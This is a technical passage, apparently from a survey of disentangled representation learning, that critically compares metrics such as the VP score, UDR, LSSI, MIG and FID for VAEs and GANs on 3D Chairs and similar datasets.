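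MIG gives the ring 0 but gives the broken line of a single variable 1, and SAP for a ring depends on the choice of zero point. A measure that doesn't depend on it is the squared correlation between a latent variable $z$ and the angle as a whole. For azimuths spread evenly around the circle, it is

$$R^2 = r(z,\cos\theta)^2 + r(z,\sin\theta)^2$$

where $r$ is the ordinary correlation. Each variable of a ring gets 1, however far someone rotates the zero point, and the broken line gets 0.61. The two ring variables still tie, so a gap between the best and second-best variable remains zero. Anyone who wants a compactness score for azimuth should treat the pair as one group and compare it with the best variable outside the group.

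Symmetrical objects add a further difficulty. Higgins and colleagues found that a β-VAE trained on dSprites encoded rotation in two latent variables, which resembled a cosine and a sine. These variables went through one cycle per full turn for the heart, two for the oval and four for the square, because a square looks the same after every quarter-turn. Similarly, an ordinary chair repeats after a full turn, a backless bench after half a turn and a square stool after a quarter-turn, while a round stool hardly changes at all. If a model encodes chairs as the β-VAE encoded these shapes, the same value of a latent variable will correspond to different azimuths for different chairs.

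This limits the score that any encoder can reach. The azimuth label has an entropy of $\ln 31$, or 3.43 nats. If a chair looks the same after every quarter-turn, its image fits about four possible azimuths, which leaves $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, of uncertainty. Even a perfect encoder could then capture only 60% of the information in the label. (The 31 angles don't divide exactly into quarters, but at 64 by 64 pixels the mismatch is hard to see.) Few chairs are fully symmetrical, so the loss over the whole collection is smaller. A researcher could measure the effect by scoring azimuth again without the stools and benches.

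### What the traversals showed

Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE with β = 5 and 32 latent variables on greyscale chairs. They compared its traversals with those of a plain VAE, InfoGAN and DC-IGN, a model trained with partial supervision. All except the plain VAE separated azimuth. The β-VAE and InfoGAN also separated width, and only the β-VAE separated leg style. A single β-VAE learned all three factors, whereas InfoGAN's continuous code captured either azimuth or width.

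The most persuasive image generated by the β-VAE shows an armchair on the round base of an office chair, a combination that does not occur in the collection. A model that had only memorised whole chairs would be unlikely to produce it, but one with separate controls for the legs and the upper part should be able to make new combinations like this.

The comparison with the other models is weaker than it looks, because the InfoGAN and DC-IGN images came from those models' own papers, where the rows were chosen for other purposes. A published figure without a row for leg style is poor evidence that InfoGAN can't learn it.

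Kim and Mnih displayed their results more fully, showing a row for each latent variable in both a β-VAE and a FactorVAE and noting which factor each variable seemed to control. They sorted the rows by KL divergence from the prior, which is a rough guide to how much the model uses each variable. They concluded that FactorVAE can learn sensible factors on chairs, and reported lower reconstruction errors for it than for the β-VAE.

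Chen and colleagues argued that the β-VAE's variable for leg style did not change the legs consistently for all chairs. Their β-TCVAE also learned two subtler properties, the chair's material and the rotation of the legs on swivel chairs. They suggested that capturing such details requires the latent variables to hold more information about the image, and the β-TCVAE penalises this information less than the β-VAE does. The explanation is consistent with the two models' training objectives, but Chen and colleagues did not test it on chairs.

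Four years later, Hu and Liu (2022) looked at the same kind of evidence and disagreed. Their paper, *β-CapsNet*, presents a model built from capsules, groups of neurons that represent an object or a part of one. They judged most of the properties learned by both the β-VAE and the β-TCVAE to be entangled. In their view, size changed together with the category of chair, and the backrest changed with both category and azimuth. They considered their own model less entangled, although they admitted its azimuth was worse than the β-TCVAE's.

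People with their own models to promote made all of these judgements by eye. Still, the complaint about size is plausible, because wide chairs in the collection are more likely to be armchairs or sofas. A generator that widens a dining chair may therefore add arms to keep the result realistic. This counts as entanglement only if size and category are separate factors, and the collection has no labels for either.

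### Rows, ranges and starting chairs

A traversal figure shows only a small selection of a model's traversals. A model with 32 latent variables has 32 possible rows for each starting chair, so a figure with three rows can leave out every variable that mixes factors.

The choice of starting chairs matters just as much for properties such as leg style. Suppose a variable changes the legs correctly on 80% of chairs and does something else on the rest. The chance that every row looks right is 51% with three random starting chairs and 11% with ten.

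The range over which a latent variable is varied can make it look disentangled or entangled. VAE latent variables have a standard normal prior, so a range from −1 to 1 covers 68% of it, −2 to 2 covers 95% and −3 to 3 covers 99.7%. Chen and colleagues used −2 to 2 for chairs. For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they went as far as six standard deviations from the mean and found that the β-VAE changed irrelevant details there. Going that far is a fair test of extrapolation, but it is weak evidence about how the model handles ordinary faces, because almost no real image has a latent value that extreme.

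Some of their CelebA rows also show only one direction of a variable, because the attribute appeared on only one side of its range. Their appendix labels one variable "mustache" in one direction and "glasses" in the other, and labels another "smile" and "shadow" in the same way. A row that shows only the mustache direction looks disentangled, whereas the full row would show two attributes under one variable. They also chose the β-VAE variables for the comparison by looking for those with the most similar meaning.

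When comparing models, the range over which each one's components are varied should match the spread of that model's values, so the ranges need not be equal. In a test on unlabelled MNIST digits, Hu and Liu varied the β-CapsNet's components between −0.15 and 0.15, but those of an ordinary capsule network between −0.3 and 0.3 or −0.6 and 0.6. The difference may be justified, since the β-CapsNet's training pushes its values towards zero. But if the ranges don't match each model's spread, the ordinary network may have had more room to change other properties.

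A more informative figure would show every latent variable the model uses and start from several randomly chosen chairs. It would vary each one between stated percentiles, such as the 5th and 95th. That would remove most of the selection, though someone would still have to judge the rows.

### The variation predictability score

Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, replace that person with a classifier. They start from the idea that if a latent variable always changes the same property, a few examples should be enough to recognise it. Their VP score works as follows:

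1. Choose a latent variable at random and draw two sets of latent values that differ only in that variable.
2. Generate an image from each set and subtract one image from the other.
3. Repeat this until there are 10,000 difference images, each labelled with the variable that changed.
4. Train a classifier on a small random part of them to name the changed variable. For chairs, this part is a tenth, or 1,000 pairs.
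5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the other 9,000.
6. Do all of this three times and average the accuracies.

Each label in step 3 is the variable that the program changed, so nobody has to annotate the images. The score also doesn't need an encoder, so it works for GANs. The training set has to be small because a classifier with enough examples could also learn to recognise complicated, entangled changes. For dSprites and 3D Shapes, where the models have fewer latent variables, Zhu and colleagues used only 1% of the pairs for training.

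On 3D Chairs, InfoGAN scored 36.7 and VPGAN, the model introduced in the same paper, scored 42.0. VPGAN's images were slightly worse by FID, a measure of image quality that matters more when comparing VAEs with GANs. In the traversals, VPGAN's azimuth variable was cleaner, while InfoGAN's also changed the shape of the chair. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that VPGAN's results were less impressive on chairs than on faces.

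The lead of 5.3 points is hard to interpret because VPGAN trains on almost the same task as the score. Its objective adds to the ordinary GAN objective a reward of

$$\alpha\, I(x_1, x_2;\, d)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two generated images and $d$ is the latent variable that differs between them. During training, an additional network looks at both images and guesses $d$, and the generator learns to make the guess easier. The score then trains a fresh classifier to make the same guess from the difference between the images. InfoGAN's objective rewards something else, the recovery of the codes' values from a single image.

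Results on other data show how much this can matter. Zhu and colleagues added the same objective to CascadeVAE, an existing disentangling VAE, and averaged the scores of ten seeds:

| Dataset | Model | VP score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | CascadeVAE | 59.2 | 91.3 |
| dSprites | with the VP objective | 65.5 | 91.7 |
| 3D Shapes | CascadeVAE | 62.3 | 94.7 |
| 3D Shapes | with the VP objective | 66.4 | 95.6 |

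The VP score rose by 6.3 and 4.1 points, but the FactorVAE score rose by only 0.4 and 0.9. Although the FactorVAE score had less room to rise, the results suggest that a model can gain several points on the VP score with little improvement on an independent score. The VP scores also had a spread of about 5 points between seeds. The two figures for chairs have no reported spread, so a different seed might have reduced or reversed the lead.

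### How well the VP score tracks the factors

To validate the VP score, Zhu and colleagues trained β-VAEs and CascadeVAEs with many settings and seeds and compared their VP and FactorVAE scores. The correlation was 0.818 on 3D Shapes but only 0.555 on dSprites. The scores disagreed on dSprites mainly for β-VAEs with a high β. These models did not encode shape and rotation but separated position and size well, so they scored high on VP and low on FactorVAE. Without them, the correlation was 0.785.

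Reporting the figure without the high-β models is reasonable, because it shows where the disagreement comes from. But nobody could remove such models on 3D Chairs, because spotting them requires knowing which factors they missed. A model that learned only azimuth and size could also score well on chairs. The FactorVAE score is itself a doubtful standard, since badly mixed representations can get a perfect result.

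The VP score can also miss mixed factors. With a linear generator, changing latent variable $d$ always produces a difference image that is a multiple of the same pattern, even if that pattern mixes several factors. If one variable always turned and widened the chair, and another always turned and narrowed it, a classifier could learn from a few examples to tell the two variables apart. Real generators aren't linear, and mixed changes probably look less consistent in them. But the score measures whether changes are recognisable, and uses this as a proxy for whether each one involves a single factor.

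The score can also be too low for a good model. Rotating a chair from front to side changes different pixels from rotating it from side to back, and rotating a stool changes few of the same pixels as rotating an armchair. Even a perfect azimuth variable would therefore produce very varied difference images, and 1,000 training pairs might not cover them. This may be one reason both scores on chairs are below 50.

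Unused latent variables lower the score too. Changing one leaves the image as it was, and the classifier can only guess which of the unused variables it was. If a model has $D$ latent variables and uses $A$ of them, with at least one unused, the highest possible accuracy is

$$\frac{A+1}{D}$$

With 30 latent variables, 10 of them unused, a perfectly disentangled model would therefore score at most 70%. On faces, Zhu and colleagues found that about a third of VPGAN's variables had no visible effect. They regarded this as a good sign, as Eastwood and Williams would, but the VP score penalizes it. A VP score is hard to interpret without knowing how many latent variables the model has and how many it uses. Chance accuracy also depends on the number of variables, falling from 10% with ten to 4% with 25.

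### Agreement between separately trained models

Another way to do without labels is to train the same kind of model several times and see whether the runs agree. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, adapt the opening line of *Anna Karenina* to make the assumption explicit: disentangled representations are all alike, but every entangled one is entangled in its own way. Their method is called Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR):

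1. Train models with several settings, and with several seeds for each setting.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same settings but different seeds.
3. For each pair, encode the same images with both models and fill a table with the strength of the relationship between every latent variable in one model and every latent variable in the other. The entries come from lasso regression or rank correlation, and their signs don't matter.
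4. Score each table, and give each model the median score of its pairs.

A table scores well if each informative variable in one model clearly matches only one variable in the other. UDR squares the largest entry in each row and column, divides it by the sum of that row or column, and averages the results. If two models have two variables each and these match perfectly, the table contains two ones and two zeros, and the score is 1. If one model's variables are a 45° rotation of the other's, every entry is 0.71, each row and column gives $0.5/1.41$, and the score is 0.35.

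The assumption has some theoretical support. A VAE's objective doesn't by itself favour any particular rotation of the latent variables, but Duan and colleagues cite work showing that, in practice, training pushes the decoder to behave locally like principal component analysis. This separates factors by how much they change the pixels, so separate runs should learn the same variables, apart from their order and signs. The argument applies to disentangling VAEs and gives no reason to expect the same of a GAN.

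The evidence for UDR is fairly good where labels exist. Across dSprites and 3D Shapes, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those from four supervised scores, which rose to 0.60 when each model was compared with models of every setting. The supervised scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so UDR agreed with them almost as well as they did with each other. Five comparisons per model were enough for a reasonable ranking.

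Duan and colleagues also tested UDR on 3D Cars, a set of rendered cars that, like 3D Chairs, is poorly labelled. A β-VAE with a UDR score of 0.81 had consistent traversals for colour, rotation, roof height and car type, while one with a score of 0.20 did not. This comparison again relies on judgement by eye, but UDR had ranked the models before anyone looked at the traversals.

A supervised score rewards only the factors on its list, even when the same variation can be described in other ways. Colour, for example, can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. Similarly, one model might separate a chair's width from its height, while another separates its overall size from its proportions. UDR can give either model a high score, provided that the runs agree.

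However, UDR doesn't penalise a model for missing factors. In one comparison, a variant of the β-VAE with only three informative variables had a UDR score of 0.90, while a β-VAE with five had 0.61. A model's score also tends towards the average of the group it is compared with, so UDR would miss one good model among bad ones. And if wide chairs usually have a certain kind of legs, every run might combine width with leg style in the same way, and UDR would count this agreement as disentanglement.

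Azimuth poses a particular problem because UDR assumes that each factor is a single number and that its latent variable rises or falls steadily with that number. Suppose two models both encode azimuth as a perfect ring, but one ring is rotated 45° from the other. Each variable in one ring then has a correlation of about 0.71 with each variable in the other. The table of correlations is the same as the one that scored 0.35 above, so UDR would give two faithful encodings of azimuth the same score as a rotated mixture.

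For GANs, Lin and colleagues (2020) proposed a related method, ModelCentrality, which selects the trained model that is most similar to all the others.

Zhou, Zelikman and colleagues (2021) instead proposed a score based on topology. They hold a latent variable at different values, generate a set of images for each value, and check whether the sets have the same overall shape, for example the same number of loops. They assume the sets will match if the variable is disentangled. Chairs could break this assumption too. All the views of an ordinary chair form a loop, but those of a round stool are nearly the same image, so even a perfect variable for chair type would produce sets of different shapes.

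### The Latent Space Separation Index

The most recent of these scores requires different latent variables to affect different parts of the output. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, designed it for tables of data as well as images. In the version they recommend, they vary one latent variable at a time and record how much each output feature changes, where a feature is a column of a data table or a pixel of an image. This gives a table $A$ with a row for every latent variable and a column for every feature. They average it over several training runs, after matching up the latent variables, whose order differs from run to run. The index is

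$$\mathrm{LSSI} = c_1 c_2\,\frac{\sum_{k<j}\sum_i |A_{ki}-A_{ji}|}{\sum_{k<j}\sum_i (A_{ki}+A_{ji})}$$

The fraction is 1 if no two latent variables affect the same feature and 0 if all of them affect every feature equally. The factor $c_1$ is the share of features that respond strongly to at least one latent variable, and $c_2$ lowers the index if one or two variables account for most of the changes.

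The assumption suits tables of data in which each hidden cause affects its own columns, but not images of a movable object. In dSprites, horizontal and vertical position are separate factors, but averaged over many images, moving a shape in either direction changes mostly the same pixels. Two perfect position variables would therefore get a value near zero. In chair images, azimuth affects almost every pixel that the chair can occupy, and leg style and width both affect the area around the legs.

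The white background would reduce the index further. If chairs appear in only half of the pixels across all images, and several variables affect that half, $c_1$ can't be much more than 0.5.

Lang and colleagues did not test 3D Chairs, but their scores on other image datasets are low, as this reasoning would predict. On MNIST, their own model, bfVAE, scored 0.18, and five other VAEs scored between 0.05 and 0.10. On CelebA, the best score was 0.12. On two synthetic tables with known factors, bfVAE scored 0.89 and 0.91. The index may still be useful for comparing models on the same images, but a score of 0.18 on MNIST doesn't mean a model is 18% disentangled.

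Those two synthetic tables are also the only data on which Lang and colleagues compared the index with supervised scores. They report that models with a higher index consistently had higher BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores. Their figures for the smaller table, which has 15 columns and four factors, don't fully support this:

| Model | Separation index | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
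| bfVAE | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| β-VAE | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The index scores DIP-VAE-I well above the β-VAE, while both supervised scores place DIP-VAE-I below the β-VAE. The differences in the supervised scores are within the spread of the ten runs, so the disagreement doesn't prove the index wrong, but the results don't show a consistent relationship between the index and the supervised scores either. The method used to fill the table matters even more. An alternative method, which predicts the latent variables from the features by sparse regression, gave an index of 0.91 for the same β-VAE.

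The index also depends on the traversal range, like the figures it is meant to improve on. The variance of a feature grows roughly with the square of the range. This mostly cancels out if all latent variables have the same range. In the synthetic tests, however, each variable's range was 15 times the standard deviation of the encoder's output for that variable. If two variables had the same effect on the output per unit, but one had twice the standard deviation of the other, it would therefore count about four times as much.

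## Comparing VAEs with GANs

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, MIG, SAP and DCI are normally computed from the latent values an encoder infers from a set of images. A VAE trains an encoder, but a plain GAN does not. To compare the two on these scores, a researcher has to get latent values for the GAN in some other way, and the method chosen can change the GAN's score a great deal.

### Latent values for a GAN

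InfoGAN's network $Q$ predicts the codes from an image, so it can serve as a makeshift encoder without further training. But $Q$ learns only from generated images, and researchers then apply it to real ones. If the generator never produces swivel chairs, $Q$ has not been trained to encode them.

$Q$ also does not estimate the ordinary noise that the generator receives along with the codes. Suppose the slant of a generated digit is $s = c + \epsilon$, where the code $c$ and the noise component $\epsilon$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. Only the sum can be recovered from the image, so $Q$'s best estimate of $c$ is $s/2$. This estimate determines the slant exactly, so a score computed from $Q$'s output would indicate a perfect slant variable, even though $c$ accounts for only half the variance in slant.

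Kim and Mnih found a case of this. They encoded MNIST digits with $Q$, kept the codes fixed and generated new images with different noise. The digit class often changed, so the noise was determining part of what the codes should control. The VAEs in these comparisons have no extra noise input, so they don't have this problem.

Another option is to train an encoder afterwards. The researcher freezes the generator and produces as many images as the encoder needs, each with known latent values. This works for any GAN, including StyleGAN2, an image generator trained without a disentangling term. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*, present a method of this kind called DisCo:

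1. Propose 64 directions in the generator's latent space.
2. Generate pairs of images that differ by a step along one direction.
3. Encode both images and take the absolute difference between the results.
4. Train the encoder and the directions together, so that differences from the same direction become similar and those from different directions become dissimilar.
5. Add a "domination loss", which pushes each direction to change only one of the encoder's outputs.

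The scores depend heavily on the encoder. In a test on 3D Shapes, Ren and colleagues' method had a MIG of 0.134 without the domination loss and 0.547 with it, while DCI disentanglement rose only from 0.68 to 0.73. Replacing the small encoder with the larger ResNet-50 reduced MIG from 0.562 to 0.03 and DCI from 0.736 to 0.07. Neither change altered the generator, so a MIG obtained this way reflects both the generator and the encoder. Ren and colleagues suggest that a powerful encoder can learn to distinguish directions that change one factor from those that also change another, so training no longer favours directions that change only one.

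Ren and colleagues acknowledge that generated images differ from real ones, but argue from their good scores that the difference has little effect. This is plausible for simple rendered scenes, which StyleGAN2 can imitate closely, but less safe to assume for chairs with thin legs and slatted backs.

The remaining option is to skip the encoder and measure the generated images, as Castro and colleagues did for MNIST. On 3D Shapes this is easy for colours, because the floor, wall and object each cover known pixels. *DisUnknown* (Xiang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) fixed the latent code for one colour, resampled the codes for all the other factors and read the colour from the resulting images. The colour stayed the same in all 10,000 images. Without the part of the method meant to preserve the colour, it stayed the same in only 56% to 69% of images, depending on which colour was fixed.

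Measuring images treats a VAE's decoder and a GAN's generator identically, which makes it the fairest option where it is available. It doesn't test whether a model can encode a real image, however, and a generator that produces only one type of chair could pass. It also needs a measuring tool. For 3D Chairs, someone could train a network on the 31 labelled azimuths, but leg style has no labels to train on. (The VP score needs neither an encoder nor a measuring tool, but it has the weaknesses described earlier.)

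### FactorVAE and β-VAE against InfoWGAN-GP

Few papers had compared VAEs with InfoGAN numerically before Kim and Mnih did so in 2018, partly because InfoGAN was hard to train. In all their InfoGAN runs on MNIST, the discriminator eventually classified every image as real, and a lower learning rate only delayed this. They therefore used InfoWGAN-GP, which keeps InfoGAN's reward for mutual information but replaces the GAN objective with one based on the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Its penalty on the discriminator's gradients makes training more stable.

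Kim and Mnih trained FactorVAE, the β-VAE and InfoWGAN-GP on dSprites with ten seeds per setting and computed the FactorVAE score. The best average was about 0.82 for FactorVAE, with γ = 40, and about 0.73 for the β-VAE, with β = 4. Both had a reconstruction error of around 45. InfoWGAN-GP's scores appear only in a plot, and Kim and Mnih call them "disappointingly low". The traversals partly explain these scores. Even the best run encoded only size properly. It used a code with just three values for the object's position, and some of its images were blank.

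The GAN had some advantages in this comparison. Kim and Mnih gave it four continuous codes and a three-way code, which matches the factors of dSprites exactly, while the VAEs had ten continuous latent variables. They also tried 11 weights for the mutual information term, six amounts of noise and two learning rates for each network. But they used a network architecture similar to the VAEs' and did not tune it extensively, although GANs are sensitive to architecture. Using a larger network or five continuous codes gave similar results. The GAN also had only five codes for five factors, so when the three-way code represented position, no code was left for shape.

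Kim and Mnih argue that if InfoGAN needs an architecture search, this is itself a weakness. That is a reasonable view for someone choosing a method, but it leaves open whether a better-designed GAN could match the VAEs.

They also repeated the 2016 MNIST experiment, with its ten-way code and two continuous codes, and showed five randomly chosen runs. The digit class changed along the continuous codes, and some values of the ten-way code produced some of the same digits. The experiment therefore did not reliably produce the clean slant and width codes of the original paper. With a third continuous code, more information about the digit class moved into the continuous codes. InfoWGAN-GP had the same problems, so stable training was not enough to solve them.

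### Adding a VAE's penalty to a GAN

A β-VAE limits how much information its latent variables hold, but InfoGAN has no such limit. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *IB-GAN*, add one. (The paper is from a 2021 conference in spite of its later date, and it compares IB-GAN with models from 2018 and before.) A small network turns the random input $z$ into ten latent variables $r$, and the generator makes the image from $r$. The objective includes a term familiar from the β-VAE,

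$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(e(r|z)\,\|\,m(r)\big)$$

where $e(r|z)$ is the distribution that the small network outputs and $m(r)$ is a standard normal prior. As in InfoGAN, another network recovers $z$ from the image. With β = 0, the model is essentially an InfoGAN. With β = 1, $r$ held almost no information about $z$ and the model behaved like a plain GAN. To encode a real image, Jeon and colleagues first estimate $z$ from it and then pass $z$ through the small network.

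They computed FactorVAE scores on dSprites and on a version with coloured shapes:

| Model | Family | dSprites | Color-dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | GAN | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |
| InfoGAN | GAN | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.55 ± 0.08 |
| IB-GAN | GAN | 0.80 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.05 |
| VAE | VAE | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.59 ± 0.06 |
| β-VAE | VAE | 0.69 ± 0.09 | 0.74 ± 0.06 |
| FactorVAE | VAE | 0.81 ± 0.07 | 0.82 ± 0.06 |
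| β-TCVAE | VAE | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.07 |

The best GAN and the best VAE differ by 0.01 on dSprites, well within the spread. The gap between the plain model and the best one is much larger, at 0.40 for GANs and 0.20 for VAEs. This suggests that the penalty on the latent variables matters more than the choice between a VAE and a GAN, and that InfoGAN's poor results in 2018 did not reflect a limit of GANs in general.

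The IB-GAN figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Jeon and colleagues searched for β between 0 and 1 and reported the values of β that gave the best average disentanglement score, which were 0.141 for dSprites and 0.071 for Color-dSprites. That search requires labels for the factors, so it could not be done on an unlabelled collection. The 0.40 for the plain GAN is hard to interpret because the paper describes this baseline as a generator and a discriminator, with no encoder, and doesn't explain where its latent values came from.

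### Image quality on 3D Chairs

A VAE can make its latent variables look more disentangled by discarding detail. If a decoder renders every chair's legs as the same grey blur, leg style can't mix with any other factor, and a score based on azimuth would not reflect the lost detail. Reconstruction error would, but a GAN doesn't reconstruct images. Comparing the two families therefore requires a quality measure that doesn't need reconstructions, usually FID.

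To compute FID, researchers pass real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and compare the resulting features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(C_r + C_g - 2(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images, and $C_r$ and $C_g$ are the covariance matrices. For a single feature, this reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. If the real chairs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a generator with the right mean but half the standard deviation scores 0.25. A generator with the right standard deviation but a mean that is off by 0.5 gets the same score. FID therefore penalises both unrealistic images and a lack of variety.

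Jeon and colleagues computed FID from 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. They gave the VAEs' decoders the same architecture as IB-GAN's generator.

| Model | FID on 3D Chairs | FID on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 56.2 | 129.7 |
| β-VAE | 91.3 | 131.0 |
| FactorVAE | 44.7 | 109.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 57.3 | 125.0 |
| GAN | 27.9 | 8.4 |
| InfoGAN | 25.6 | 9.3 |
| IB-GAN | 25.5 | 7.4 |

Every GAN produced better chairs than every VAE, and the gap was far larger on CelebA's celebrity faces. The β-VAE's penalty clearly reduced image quality, with an FID of 91.3 compared with 56.2 for the plain VAE (lower is better). However, the β-VAE had a higher disentanglement score than the plain VAE on dSprites, so a paper that reported only one of these measures would miss either the improvement in disentanglement or the loss of image quality.

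Disentangling doesn't always reduce image quality, since FactorVAE's chairs had a lower (better) FID than the plain VAE's. A good FID also doesn't imply disentanglement. The plain GAN's FID on chairs was close to IB-GAN's, but its FactorVAE score on dSprites was half of IB-GAN's.

The paper reports no spread for FID, so small differences in this table, such as IB-GAN's lead of 0.1 over InfoGAN, mean little. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise the same quantity using different estimates, but their scores are 12.6 points apart, possibly more because of their settings than their methods. The evidence for what the models learned about chairs again comes from traversals. Jeon and colleagues identified azimuth, scale, leg type, back length and width in IB-GAN. They say InfoGAN hardly captures such attributes, but cite earlier papers for this.

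### MIG on MNIST and 3D Chairs

DisUnknown is unusual in reporting a label-based score on both MNIST and 3D Chairs. It is a hybrid, with VAE-style encoders and a GAN's discriminator, and it trains with labels for some factors. Everything without a label goes into a single "unknown" factor. Xiang and colleagues compared it with three unsupervised VAEs and two other methods that use labels, Pairwise-VAE and LORD:

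| Method | Labels in training | MIG on MNIST | MIG on 3D Chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | none | 0.279 | 0.031 |
| FactorVAE | none | 0.071 | 0.098 |
| β-TCVAE | none | 0.568 | 0.115 |
| Pairwise-VAE | one factor | 0.760 | 0.212 |
| LORD | one factor | 0.582 | 0.284 |
| DisUnknown | one factor | 0.978 | 0.404 |

MNIST has labels for the digit class but not for the other factor, "style", so the score can only concern class. β-TCVAE's score of 0.568 is therefore no evidence about slant, width or thickness, and it isn't comparable with the MIGs that Castro and colleagues reported for InfoGAN on five measured attributes. On 3D Chairs, the two factors are the chair model and rotation, which combines azimuth and elevation.

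The three methods trained with labels had the highest scores on both collections, and Xiang and colleagues concede that comparing them with unsupervised methods is "somewhat unfair". The table includes no unsupervised GAN, so the effect of a discriminator can't be separated from the effect of labels, and DisUnknown's lead doesn't show that GANs disentangle better than VAEs.

MIG also has a different meaning here. Xiang and colleagues assign a group of latent variables to each factor and compare the groups:

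$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(S_{kk} - \max_{g\neq k} S_{kg}\Big)$$

$N$ is the number of factors, and $S_{kg}$ is the highest normalised mutual information between the label of factor $k$ and any single latent variable in the group for factor $g$. Two variables in the same group can both encode the digit class without lowering the score, whereas ordinary MIG would be zero. The grouped score also penalises DisUnknown less for encoding rotation as a ring in two variables. But the unsupervised VAEs have no such groups, and the paper doesn't explain how it applied the formula to them. If it used ordinary MIG, those models were scored more strictly than DisUnknown.

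The scores on chairs are low even with labels, probably in part because the chair model is a factor with 1,393 values and the formula counts only the information that a single latent variable can hold about it.

LORD required special treatment because it outputs an exact code for each image, without a distribution around it. Under the version of MIG that uses the encoder's full distribution, each image then has a unique value, so every latent variable seems to identify every label perfectly and all the gaps are zero. Xiang and colleagues added random noise to LORD's codes, choosing the amount that gave LORD the highest average MIG on 3D Chairs. The same problem can arise with a GAN if the encoder trained for it outputs exact values. Sorting the values into bins avoids this, but the VAEs' values should then be sorted into the same bins.

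The most surprising figures are FactorVAE's 0.071 and β-TCVAE's 0.568 on MNIST. Both methods add weight to the total correlation, and their settings were not very far apart. FactorVAE's γ of 10 corresponds to a β of 11, and β-TCVAE had a β of 6. The eightfold difference could come from the estimation method, the weight or the seed, but the table gives no spread to help decide which.

### When the scores disagree about GANs

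Ren and colleagues scored methods from both families on several datasets, with 25 runs for most of them. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE represent the VAEs. InfoGAN-CR is a variant of InfoGAN from Lin and colleagues. The other methods search for meaningful directions in a pretrained StyleGAN2, which then needs an encoder before anyone can compute these scores. The table gives average results on 3D Shapes and on the robot-arm images of MPI3D:

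| Method | 3D Shapes, MIG | 3D Shapes, FactorVAE score | MPI3D, MIG | MPI3D, FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| GANspace | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| LatentDiscovery | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| ClosedForm | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| DeepSpectral | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
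| DisCo | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

DisCo has the highest MIG on both 3D Shapes and MPI3D. ClosedForm has the highest FactorVAE score on both. DisCo's FactorVAE score is third on 3D Shapes, and on MPI3D it is the lowest of the five methods that use a pretrained GAN. The most likely reason the two scores disagree is DisCo's domination loss, which trains the encoder to respond with one output at a time. MIG rewards this compactness, while the FactorVAE score is unaffected by it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement and point to traversals on 3D Shapes in which, judging by eye, they find DisCo better than the alternatives.

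The ranking of VAEs and GANs also changes with the dataset. On MPI3D, every GAN-based method has a much higher FactorVAE score than the two VAEs. On Cars3D, a set of rendered cars, InfoGAN-CR scored only 0.41, while FactorVAE scored 0.91 and β-TCVAE 0.86. The VAEs' results on MPI3D look suspicious. FactorVAE scored 0.15, about what random guessing would give with seven factors (0.14), yet its DCI of 0.24 is the same as InfoGAN-CR's. A problem in the evaluation may explain this better than a complete failure to learn.

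Ren and colleagues also applied DisCo to a plain VAE, trained without an extra disentangling term. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing only the model family. On 3D Shapes, the GAN version had the higher MIG (0.51 compared with 0.33), but the VAE version had the higher DCI (0.84 compared with 0.71) and FactorVAE score (0.96 compared with 0.88).

Two details of the design limit these comparisons. DisCo's encoder has 32 outputs, whereas the VAEs have ten latent variables. The 25 runs of DisCo on a GAN used only five generators, with five encoders each, so they provide less independent evidence about GANs than 25 separately trained generators would.

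### Method, settings and luck

Several of the gaps above could be due to random seeds and settings. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) measured how much these matter. They trained 12,600 models, using six kinds of disentangling VAE with six regularisation strengths (such as the β of a β-VAE) and 50 seeds on each of seven datasets. All the models had the same architecture and ten latent variables. The study did not include GANs, MNIST or 3D Chairs.

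On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the seed. On Cars3D, a run with a poor setting and a good seed often beat one with a good setting and a bad seed. No method was consistently the best, although Locatello and colleagues note that other ranges of settings might have favoured some methods. These percentages apply only to differences among VAEs, but they make it risky to conclude anything from a table like DisUnknown's, which gives one figure per method.

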